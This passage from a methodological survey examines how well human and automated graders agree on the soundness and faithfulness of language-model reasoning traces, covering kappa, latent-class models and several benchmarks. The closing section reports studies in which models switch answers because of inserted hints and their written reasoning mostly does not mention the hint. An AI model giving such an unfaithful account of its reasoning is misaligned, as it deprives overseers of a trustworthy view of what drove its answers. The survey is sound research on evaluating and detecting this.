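| 10% | 0.46 | 0.68 | 64% |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 25% |

The third column is the square root of the second. If "flawed" is coded as 1 and "sound" as 0, the covariance between a grader's label and the true label is π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1). Dividing this by the two standard deviations, √(q(1 − q)) and √(π(1 − π)), gives the correlation, and squaring the correlation gives the formula for kappa. Under these assumptions, kappa understates how closely each grader tracks the truth, because the other grader's mistakes also lower it.

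This result is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether flawed traces end in wrong answers more often than sound ones. If grading mistakes are unrelated to the answers, they multiply the true correlation by √κ, which makes it look weaker. With κ = 0.46, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.34. Thompson and Walter (1988) studied the corresponding problem in epidemiology in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, using odds ratios, and concluded that kappa can indicate validity in some circumstances. They warn that the quality of measurement may vary and that the two graders' errors may not be independent. They also recommend measuring kappa in a population where the condition is about as common as in the intended application, and the table shows why.

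Even when graders make mistakes independently, high agreement can come from graders who are consistently wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two people who always choose the wrong one of two labels have a chance-corrected agreement of 100%. In that case Se + Sp − 1 is −1, but the formula squares it, which gives 1. They found no such labelling in their own data, and it is hard to imagine in the grading of arithmetic. A milder version could occur if graders were told to look for a sign of unfaithfulness that was actually more common in faithful traces.

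### When graders rely on the same cue

*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews a more general definition of kappa, which Bloch and Kraemer proposed for two interchangeable raters. Each item has its own probability p of being flagged, and kappa is the variance of p across items divided by P(1 − P), where P is the average of p. In the previous example, p is 0.8 for every flawed step and 0.05 for every sound one, which gives the formula above. But the definition doesn't depend on whether the flagged items are flawed, so kappa will be high whenever graders reliably flag some items and pass others, for whatever reason.

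Suppose the reason is a visible cue, L, such as whether a trace looks coherent. Write R for a grader's label and T for the true label, and assume that the labels depend on T only through L. For a cue that is either present or absent,

corr(R, T) = corr(R, L) × corr(L, T)

If two equally accurate graders make independent mistakes in applying the cue, the derivation from the previous section still works with L in place of T, so kappa is the square of corr(R, L). It measures how consistently the graders respond to the cue, but gives no information about corr(L, T), how well the cue indicates the truth.

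Here is a constructed case. Two graders decide whether each of 100 traces is faithful. Seventy of the traces look coherent and 30 do not. Looks are uninformative, because 60% of the traces are faithful in both groups. The graders go by looks, with an occasional slip:

| | Grader B: "faithful" | Grader B: "unfaithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: "faithful" | 68 | 2 |
| Grader A: "unfaithful" | 2 | 28 |

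The two graders agree on 96 of the 100 traces. Each calls 70 traces faithful, so expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and κ = 0.38/0.42 = 0.90. But only 42 of the 70 traces a grader calls faithful are likely to be faithful, and only 12 of the 30 called unfaithful are likely to be unfaithful, so each grader can expect to be right on 54 traces. Assigning 70 "faithful" and 30 "unfaithful" labels at random would do equally well, and calling every trace faithful would be right on 60.

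Adjudication would barely change this, because the graders have only four disagreements to discuss. On the other 96 traces, their shared verdict is right 54% of the time. Adding ten more graders who also graded by appearance wouldn't help. An automated judge that did the same would agree with the human graders at a kappa of about 0.90, and a research team might report that it had validated the judge.

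Now keep the graders' behaviour the same and change only how informative the cue is:

| Faithful among coherent-looking traces | Faithful among the rest | κ | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 98% |
| 80% | 30% | 0.90 | 76% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.90 | 54% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.90 | 42% |

The graders could produce exactly the same labels in all four rows. Kappa, AC1, alpha and the other agreement coefficients are calculated from those labels, so each would have the same value in every row.

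How much this matters depends on what people are grading. When they judge whether a step is sound, graders can redo the calculation or look up the source, so their labels can depend directly on the truth. A high kappa is then reasonable evidence of accuracy, provided the graders do check. They may still make the same mistakes when some errors are hard to spot. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of people marking names in a collection of texts, who all tended to miss the same difficult ones. Graders could easily miss the same subtle gap in a proof.

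When graders judge whether a trace faithfully reports what drove the answer, they have only the prompt, the trace and the answer to go on. This material limits how accurate even ideal graders can be, and we can't tell from their agreement where that limit is.

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, reports that automated judges sometimes favour whichever of two responses comes first. A judge with this bias can be perfectly consistent, and two judges can share it. The chapter's remedy is to swap the order of the responses. This doesn't change which response is better, so a judge that goes by position will contradict itself. Repeating the original comparison, or adding a similar judge, would not reveal the bias.

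### Shared mistakes in training data

Labels that contain a shared mistake can also make a model trained on them look better than it is. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this in a simulation where they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five possible labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder's mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

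When the simulated coder made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. Random mistakes contain no pattern to learn, so they had little effect on what the network learned, even at low kappas. Its score against the corrupted labels was too low because some of the answers counted as wrong were right.

The result was different when the coder overused the rarest label. The network learned to overuse it too, and its score was too high because the test labels contained the same error. When the items' features strongly predicted the true labels, this inflation appeared only if kappa was below about 0.55. When the features were weak predictors, it could appear even with kappa above 0.8, a common threshold for good data in computational linguistics. The cause of the inflation is general, though the exact thresholds are specific to this simulation.

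Process reward models trained on human labels can have the same problem. If graders tend to pass false steps that are confidently worded, a model can learn to do the same and still score well on other labels from those graders. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem in the 78.2% they reported for their model, because they checked final answers against an answer key.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the items on which coders disagree. For example, one coder might often label rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions while another labels them correctly. They acknowledge that this will not reveal some harmful patterns. The test cannot work with only two labels, because every disagreement pairs one label with the other. It also doesn't cover the items on which graders agree, which in the constructed case include all the mistakes that both graders made.

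### Is reliability necessary for validity?

Textbooks often describe reliability as necessary for validity. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that if coders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data. They compare inconsistent coders to witnesses whose contradictory accounts make it hard for others to know what happened. They add that good agreement cannot ensure validity, since two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

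Reliability is therefore not sufficient, as with the bathroom scale that always reads too high. The general definition of kappa makes this precise. For interchangeable graders who work separately,

corr(R, T) = √κ × corr(p, T)

where p is again the probability that an item receives a flag. The second factor cannot exceed 1, so √κ is an upper limit on how well one grader's labels can correlate with the truth. A kappa of 0.90 allows a correlation of up to 0.95, but the actual value could be zero, as it is in the constructed case, or even negative. A kappa of 0.16 limits the correlation to 0.40.

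Low kappa therefore rules out highly accurate individual labels, unless one label is rare, because the limit also falls in that case. A group of graders can still produce accurate labels when kappa is low. Suppose half the steps are flawed and each grader is right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Kappa between any two graders is only 0.16, which Landis and Koch would call "slight", but a majority vote is right 84% of the time with five graders, 95% with 15 and 98% with 25.

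The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter overstates the need for consistency when it says that an evaluation whose results change every time "cannot be measuring anything about the model". A noisy measurement can contain some information, and averaging can recover it. The chapter recommends pooling several independent judges for this reason.

The necessity claim is correct if it refers to the labels researchers use. The majority labels from two separate panels of 15 such graders would agree at a kappa of 0.81, so they are reliable even though individual labels aren't. Papers often report kappa between individuals but then use a majority or adjudicated label, so the reported kappa may overstate the effect of random mistakes on the final label. Pooling does not reduce mistakes that graders share. In the constructed case, the majority label from 25 graders who all judge by appearance would still be right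 about 54% of the time.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Some statistical methods, called latent-class models, estimate graders' accuracy from their labels alone. They treat each item's true label as an unknown and estimate it together with the graders' accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a well-known version for errors in patient records.

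Besides the true labels, their model estimates how common each true label is and how likely each grader is to give each label to an item with a given true label. A computer can start with a provisional answer key, such as the majority vote, and calculate each grader's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability of each true label for every item, which gives a better key, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

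The results can differ from a majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, adapted here to reasoning steps, 20% of the steps are flawed. Grader A flags 75% of the flawed steps but also 40% of the sound ones, B flags 65% and 30%, and C flags 90% and 20%. A and B flag one step and C does not. The probability of this combination is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 if the step is flawed and 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 if it is sound. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives an 11% probability that the step is flawed, although two of the three graders flagged it. A and B flag too many sound steps for their votes to outweigh C's.

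Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that this approach needs at least three graders unless researchers add further assumptions. With two graders and two labels, the data provide three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the prevalence. With three graders, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. The common design in which two people grade the same traces therefore doesn't provide enough data by itself to make these estimates.

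Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to 45 English words, each in about 1,000 sentences. Trained students had labelled which dictionary sense the word had in each sentence, and their agreement was often poor, with an alpha below 0.50 for 20 of the words. The researchers then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from online workers. For 42 of the 45 words, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to at least 80% of its estimated labels. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

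These results support the argument that many noisy labels can be more useful than one label from a trained person. But the 0.99 is the model's own estimate, calculated as if the workers' mistakes were independent. If 15 people choose the same wrong sense because its definition is misleading, the model counts them as 15 separate pieces of evidence. Something like this may have happened with the verb "meet". In 19% of cases, the trained annotator chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need", while the most popular choice among the workers was "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's next version dropped the workers' preferred sense. The two definitions are so close that it is debatable whether the annotator or the workers were wrong, and a high probability from the model cannot settle that question.

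Walter and Irwig give a clearer example of how dependence can mislead. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that reader 2 missed 36% of the men with thickening of the lung lining, compared with 24% and 25% for readers 1 and 3. Reader 2 also had the most false alarms. But the data are equally consistent with readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes, and Walter and Irwig warn that an observer can then appear less skilful only because the others' errors are correlated. Similarly, a grader of reasoning traces who ignored polished writing and checked the substance could be rated the worst if the other graders were swayed by the polish.

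The model fits the hidden division of the items that best explains the graders' agreement, and this need not be the true one. If three graders in the constructed case judged traces by how coherent they looked, the model would divide the traces into those that look coherent and those that don't. It would estimate that each grader was 98% accurate and that 70% of the traces were faithful, when the correct figures are 54% and 60%.

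*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) collects real cases in which researchers could check such estimates against an answer key. One is from Pepe and Janes's study of three hearing tests on 666 people. In another, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways about poor grades and compared their replies with the university's records.

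| | Error rate estimated without the key | Error rate measured with the key |
|---|---|---|
| First hearing test: false alarms | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| First hearing test: missed impairments | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| "Did you ever receive a grade of 'D' or 'F' for a class?": missed cases | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| "What was the worst grade you ever received?": missed cases | 1.2% | 25.0% |

In the survey, about a quarter of the graduates with a poor grade on record did not report it in reply to either question. Many of them presumably gave consistent answers because they had forgotten the grade or were embarrassed by it, and the model treated their consistent answers as accurate. Its estimates of false alarms, where people reported a poor grade that they didn't have, were close to the correct figures.

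Building on work by Uebersax, Spencer proves that under fairly broad conditions the true error rates are at least as high as those the model defines, so the bias tends to make graders look too accurate. Pepe and Janes conclude in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) that the standard estimates for three tests "clearly have no basis" if the errors are not independent.

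With four or more graders, there are more frequencies than unknowns, so researchers can test the independence assumption. Walter and Irwig caution that such a test may have little power to detect a problem. Researchers can also use models that allow for related errors, but they must then choose how the errors are related. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that this choice also matters. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that researchers can rarely use the data to distinguish between the competing models.

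The most effective remedy is to get the true answer for some of the items. In follow-up work that the NIH also describes, Albert and Dodd found that knowing the true answer for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to assumptions about how the errors were related. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, likewise recommends collecting some definitive diagnoses when the model fits poorly and the disease is rare. To check grades for soundness, a team could run a proof checker on a random sample of formal proofs and compare the results with the graders' labels. To check grades for faithfulness, the team would have to run experiments on the model, because more human labels could contain the same shared mistakes.

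## How well do graders agree on whether the steps are sound?

In the studies below, chance-corrected agreement on whether steps are sound ranges from 0.46 to 0.82. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers set up the task and which traces they kept.

### The benchmarks of 2024

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, a collection of three language models' step-by-step answers to questions that require several facts. They split the grading of soundness into two tasks. In the attribution task, graders compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and labeled it fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported. In the logic task, graders assumed that every stated fact was true and judged only whether a step followed from the earlier ones. For example, if earlier steps put the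 population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, the inference that Texas has more people is correct, even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

Five people graded nearly every item, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. The team examined the steps on which no label won three of the five votes. Among the attribution steps, the most common difficulty was deciding how much general knowledge a grader could bring to the paragraph (26%), followed by the definitions of the labels (24%). Among the logic steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, and in 29% an earlier inference was already wrong. Better instructions could probably resolve some of these disputes, as the paper suggests.

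Attribution also covers only whether the paragraphs given to the graders support a step, so a step that graders agree is unsupported may still be true. When the team checked 40 steps that the graders had called unsupported, 21 were factually correct. In 13 of those 21, the paragraph was relevant, but a reader needed further knowledge to connect it to the step, such as which football clubs play in the Spanish league.

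In *ProcessBench*, experts looked for the earliest error in each mathematical solution. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The table shows how often the first three experts gave the same verdict.

| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
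| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls in both columns as the problems get harder. The gap between the columns arises partly because experts who pass a solution don't have to pick a step. Experts who all reject a solution still count as disagreeing if they pick different steps, and the flawed Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average.

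The percentages also overstate how often the experts agreed, because they cover only the solutions that stayed in the benchmark. By these figures, the first three experts were unanimous on about 2,240 of the 3,400 retained solutions. The team discarded roughly 30% of solutions, almost all for lack of agreement. With those included, the first three experts were unanimous on only about 46% of solutions.

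### Three studies from 2026

The highest agreement on soundness is a kappa of 0.82 in *GRACE*, for whether the supplied documents support a step. For the type of error, kappa was 0.75. Pham and colleagues had chosen traces on which three model judges disagreed, to find difficult cases. The high kappa suggests that people can agree on cases where model judges don't.

However, several features of the design made agreement easier. The four graders trained on a fixed list of error types. They worked in two pairs, and each pair first decided whether a trace was suitable for the task. The grading screen highlighted the correct answer. Unsupported steps were common, at 29% to 49% depending on the source of the questions, which avoided the low kappa values that rare categories can produce.

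In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had graders answer several separate questions about each trace. The traces came from 2,598 responses by three models to questions that require combining facts from several passages. Two of six graders labelled each response. They judged the steps before seeing the model's answer, then judged whether the trace supported that answer before seeing the correct one. The table gives their agreement before adjudication. The last column shows specific agreement on the rarer label, such as "unsound".

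| Question for the grader | Raw agreement | Alpha | Specific agreement, rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the step make a substantive claim? | 99.9% | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Is the step sound? | 95.1% | 0.726 | 0.754 |
| Does the trace pursue what the question asked? | 97.1% | 0.739 | 0.755 |
| Do the trace's claims establish the model's answer? | 97.7% | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| Would those claims establish the correct answer? | 95.0% | 0.759 | 0.787 |
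| Is the model's answer correct? | 99.7% | 0.990 | 0.992 |

The two questions with values near 0.99 are clerical. For example, a grader only has to compare an answer with the reference answer to decide whether it is correct. Soundness has the lowest alpha of the six. Of the roughly 1,500 steps that at least one grader called unsound, both graders called 910 unsound, or about 60%.

These graders may have been at least as good as those of *GRACE* despite their lower alpha, because only about 10% of their labels were "unsound", which lowers alpha for a given level of skill. They gave matching labels on 95.1% of steps, whereas the kappa of 0.82 in *GRACE*, with 29% to 49% of steps flagged, corresponds to matching labels on about 91% or 92%. If half the steps had been unsound and the graders had still matched on 95.1%, alpha would have been 0.90.

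The study's main finding is that a trace can pass every step-level check and still fail. One question was which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly wrote that *Moonstruck*'s director, Norman Jewison, was born in 1926, that *Please Give*'s director, Nicole Holofcener, was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born earlier. It then answered *Please Give*, even though all five of its steps were sound and showed that the answer was *Moonstruck*.

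Chu and colleagues found 145 responses in which every step was sound but the trace as a whole failed. In 69 of them, as in the film example, the trace established the correct answer but the model submitted a different one. In 51, the trace addressed a different question from the one asked, and in 25 the reasoning ended too early. A benchmark that collects only step labels would count all 145 as flawless. Another 371 responses contained an unsound step but addressed the question and gave the answer their reasoning led to.

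*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the format of *ProcessBench* to science and logic, with 3,595 solutions in nine subjects. Three graders with bachelor's degrees looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their verdicts, in up to two rounds. The team kept a solution if at least two graders then agreed. Among the retained solutions, the share on which all three agreed ranged from 72.0% for mixed forms of logical reasoning to 92.1% for inductive reasoning.

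*LSR-Ben* discarded about 15% of its solutions, half the rate of *ProcessBench*. The lower rate doesn't show that physics or logic is easier to grade than mathematics, because *LSR-Ben* required two matching verdicts instead of *ProcessBench*'s three and let the original graders persuade each other.

### Why agreement varies between studies

Differences in agreement between studies are hard to attribute to a single cause, because a new benchmark usually changes the questions, the graders and the instructions at once. The best evidence is for the effect of difficulty, since *ProcessBench* used the same procedure on easier and harder problems and found lower agreement on the harder ones.

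Reference solutions probably raise agreement too, because they spare graders from solving the problem and give everyone the same standard. But a grader who knows that the final answer is wrong knows there is an error somewhere, and may settle on the first step that departs from the reference solution even if that step is a valid alternative. Several graders with the same reference could all make this mistake. The staged design of Chu and colleagues prevents it for step labels, because graders commit to those before they see any answer.

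The size of a step affects agreement even if the graders' judgments stay the same. Suppose two graders notice the same sign error, but one places it in the line where the minus sign disappears and the other in the next line, where the wrong value first appears. They disagree if the lines are separate steps but agree if both lines belong to one step. *LSR-Ben*, like *ProcessBench*, used a language model to make the steps more even in size. Agreement also depends on whether it is measured over steps or whole traces. Graders in the study by Chu and colleagues matched on 95.1% of individual steps, but on only 89.9% of traces when the question was whether every step was sound.

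Asking graders a narrower question removes some sources of disagreement. Once a solution contains an error, graders can reasonably disagree about the steps that build on it. For example, if a model finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then doubles it correctly to get 4, the doubling is valid but its result is wrong. *ProcessBench* and *LSR-Ben* avoid this problem by asking only for the first error. PRM800K partly avoids it too, because the solutions in the second phase of its test set all end at their first error. However, such labels don't show how many other errors a solution contains.

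Graders can also classify errors by their consequences. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, graders separate fatal errors, which prevent a proof from reaching its conclusion, from recoverable ones, which someone could repair without changing the main strategy. This means graders don't have to treat a missing detail and a false theorem alike. But they can also disagree about whether an error is repairable, because that judgment can depend on how much mathematics the grader knows.

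The choice of graders can matter as much as the instructions. The clearest evidence comes from outside AI, in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026). An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Five people read tweets about immigration and COVID-19 and decided whether each contained an enthymeme and which part was missing. Graders of reasoning traces often must make a similar judgment about whether an unstated premise is too obvious to mention or leaves a real gap.

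All five graders followed the same guidelines, after an introductory session and a practice batch with feedback, but alpha still ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches. The same three graders produced the two highest values, 0.693 and 0.753. One of those three, working with the other two graders, produced the two lowest, 0.218 and 0.280. Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that the make-up of the team mattered more than the content of the tweets. Team make-up can't be the whole explanation, since a third combination of graders produced values from 0.324 to 0.544 over three batches. Fatigue may have contributed, as the graders reported that their work got worse after about two hours.

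If a paper on reasoning traces reports one kappa from one pair of graders, another pair with the same instructions might have produced a very different figure. Training helps graders agree by teaching them shared conventions, such as treating any uncited fact as unsupported. This makes grading more consistent, but agreement on a convention is not evidence that it identifies bad reasoning.

### What happens when researchers discard disputed items

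Removing items that graders disagree on makes the remaining labels more accurate on average, which is a sensible aim for an answer key. It also removes most of the evidence about how good the graders are.

Consider 1,000 traces, half of them flawed. Of these, 700 are easy, and each of two graders is right about 98% of them. The other 300 are hard, and each grader is right about 60%. Their mistakes are independent within each group. The graders will agree on about 829 traces, for a kappa of 0.66. Here is what happens if the team keeps only those:

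| | Easy traces | Hard traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before discarding | 700 | 300 |
| Discarded | 27 | 144 |
| Kept, both graders right | 672 | 108 |
| Kept, both graders wrong | fewer than 1 | 48 |

The graders agree on every remaining trace only because the team removed the ones they disagreed on. This removed nearly half of the hard traces, compared with 4% of the easy ones. Mistakes that both graders made are still in the benchmark, and 31% of the remaining hard traces have the wrong label. A third grader of equal skill would score about 90% on this benchmark, but would be right on only 87% of the original traces. Benchmarks built this way likewise tend to overstate how well an automated judge would do on unfiltered traces.

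Both *ProcessBench* and *LSR-Ben* removed a second kind of item that would have been even more informative, solutions with a wrong final answer that the graders all passed. If the answer key is right, such a solution must contain an error, so we know the graders missed it without asking another expert. In *ProcessBench* these cases made up fewer than 1%, mostly at olympiad level. That low figure is mildly reassuring about the experts, but they had the reference answers and so could see that something was wrong before they looked for the faulty step. There is no such check for solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

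Researchers can also filter questions before anyone grades a trace. Chu and colleagues started with 1,300 questions and removed 434 because the question was ambiguous, the evidence didn't settle it, or the reference answer didn't match the evidence. This was reasonable, since graders can't fairly judge how a model uses defective evidence. But the alpha of 0.726 applies only to questions with clean evidence, and agreement on ordinary questions could well be lower.

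Other ways of handling disputes discard less data. The REVEAL team put the 18% of answers that contained a low-agreement step in a separate subset and published all five labels for every item. Chu and colleagues kept every disputed response, 31.7% of the total, and had a further grader decide. Adjudication keeps the hard cases, but one person then decides the final label on each disputed point.

Agreement that graders reach after seeing each other's work needs similar caution. In the enthymeme study, two validators reviewed the labels after seeing what the original graders had written, and agreed with those graders more often than the graders had agreed with one another. Pastor and Oostdijk explicitly decline to treat this as evidence that the majority was right, and they calculate alpha from the original labels only. The same applies to the graders of *LSR-Ben*, who changed their verdicts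 after reading their colleagues' arguments. Some will have recognised a real error, but others may have deferred to a confident explanation.

### Do graders find errors that are known to be there?

A direct test of accuracy is to give people traces whose errors the researchers already know about, usually because they put them there.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in explanations of moral judgments about scenes that combined an image and a text. They took explanations that two people had checked for errors and edited some to leave out an important step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. Each of 800 online participants read one explanation and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error. Participants flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the invented details and 39.4% of the omissions,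 as well as 15.5% of the unedited explanations.

Two people who checked the edited explanations for the team agreed with a kappa of 0.84 and confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases. They were checking for a particular kind of error, whereas the participants did not know whether there was an error at all. The checkers' high agreement therefore gives little idea of how many errors people would find on their own. Park and colleagues have no kappa for the participants because each saw only one explanation. If half the explanations had contained an omission and readers made mistakes independently, the detection rates would imply a kappa of only 0.07 between two readers. The same calculation for contradictions gives 0.29.

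The figure for omissions is probably too pessimistic. A reader could notice a missing step and still reasonably answer that the explanation contained no factual or logical *error*. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Wording made a large difference when the team gave the task to model judges. The judges detected 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with the same 20% rate of false alarms. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they detected 90% but also raised false alarms on half of the clean explanations.

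Style also affected people. The team randomly assigned hedged or confident wording to the explanations, and participants flagged an error in 50.4% of the hedged ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Because confident wording can sway graders in the same direction, they can agree without being accurate.

Readers can check more in mathematical reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 university students solutions to grade-school problems, most of which contained one planted error. With ordinary text, the students correctly judged 73.5% of solutions and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time. With a diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it depended on, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%. The reasoning was the same in both formats, so such studies partly measure how easy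 the trace is to read.

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were flawed, so a student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90% on the verdicts, more than any group in the study. Whether students identified the flawed step is the better measure, because a guess among four to seven steps will usually be wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that someone can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason and still count as correct. They compiled solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on what is wrong in each flawed one. Researchers can use these notes to test whether a grader found the real problem. Agreement on the location of an error may also deserve more weight than agreement that an error exists, since graders are less likely to pick the same wrong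 step by accident.

Neither the online participants nor the students resemble the graders of *ProcessBench*, who had advanced training, passed an examination and worked with reference solutions. The detection rates of the participants and students show how much readers can miss, but they can't be applied directly to experts. Experts miss things too. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automated grader for olympiad proofs whose average scores for 14 models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The grader also showed potential for catching subtleties that the human graders might have overlooked, so when it disagrees with an expert about a proof, the expert isn't necessarily right. However, averages can match well even when many individual grades differ, and the paper recommends using the automated grader alongside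 human verification.

The expert judges of *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs, marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, but their confidence doesn't show that they were accurate. After several hundred proofs, the team began showing them a language model's summary of possible issues, without a final verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. That may be true, but a summary that every judge reads could also draw them all to the same issues and away from others. To check for this, the team compared how often the judges agreed with that model before and after the change.

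None of these studies measured how many unannounced errors a trained pair of graders would find in the same kind of traces on which they reached their kappa, which is what a reader of a kappa would most like to know. It is reasonable to expect that graders who agree are usually right about elementary mathematics and about claims they can look up in a short document. The evidence for this is much weaker for olympiad-level proofs and missing premises, where agreement is lower and errors are harder to see.

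### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every inference follows by fixed rules from stated definitions, axioms and earlier results. If someone translates an argument into the checker's language and the checker accepts it, the formal conclusion almost certainly follows from the formal premises. Fatigue and confident wording don't affect the result, so where formalisation is feasible, a proof checker is a far better test of soundness than another human opinion.

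The checker's verdict applies to the formal version, so someone has to establish that that version means the same as the original. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A formal statement about subtraction may therefore look faithful but mean something different, and the checker cannot compare it with what the writer of the informal trace intended.

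A second gap is between a step's conclusion and the reason given for it. Suppose a trace contains the step "91 is odd, so 91 is not prime". The conclusion is true, since 91 is 7 × 13, and a checker will accept a proof that uses those factors. But the reason is bad, because odd numbers such as 7 can be prime. Whoever formalised the step has repaired it, so the accepted proof is no evidence that the original inference was sound, and it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

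To test the inference itself, the translator has to decide which unstated premise the step relies on. If the premise is "no odd number is prime", a checker can confirm that it is false. If the premise is "if 91 is odd, then 91 is not prime", it is true and the argument is valid. Anyone can make any argument valid by adding a premise that links its reasons to its conclusion, which Pastor and Oostdijk describe as a well-known objection to judging everyday arguments by logical validity. A checker can't choose between the two premises, so a person or a model must. Graders could disagree about that choice just as the readers of the tweets did.

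A failed formalisation is harder to interpret than a successful one. The step may be false, the translation may be poor, or the proof may need a result that nobody has formalised yet. A team can sometimes resolve this by trying to prove that the step's claim is false. If the checker accepts that proof and the translation is accurate, graders who passed the step were wrong, however well they agreed.

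## How can one test whether the written reasoning drove the answer?

A proof checker can show that a step is valid, but not that the model relied on it. Researchers check for reliance with intervention tests, in which they change the prompt, the trace or the model and observe what happens to the answer.

| Test | What researchers change | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted hint | They add a hint that switches the model's answer | The trace cites the hint |
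| Truncation | They cut the trace short and ask for an answer | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | They put an error into one step and let the model continue from there | The answer changes |
| Filler | They replace the whole trace with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | They reword the start of the trace and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Unlearning | They train the content of one step out of the model | The answer changes |

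### Inserted hints

The hint test goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. According to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model's answers followed the bias, but its traces gave other reasons and did not mention it.

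In the usual version, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a different option. When the model switches to the hinted option, they check the trace for any mention that the hint played a part. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both are reasoning models, trained to write long traces before they answer.

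Disclosure depends heavily on the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), R1's disclosure rate ranged from 0% to 59% across seven kinds of hint. Disclosure also depends on the model. In the same paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, never exceeded 7%. Young ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

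The measured rate of disclosure depends on what counts as disclosure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied different classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A keyword search backed by a panel of three language models found disclosure in 82.6% of them. A single model judge, asked whether the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%. For hints in which a person suggests an answer, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%, and kappa between the two methods was 0.06.

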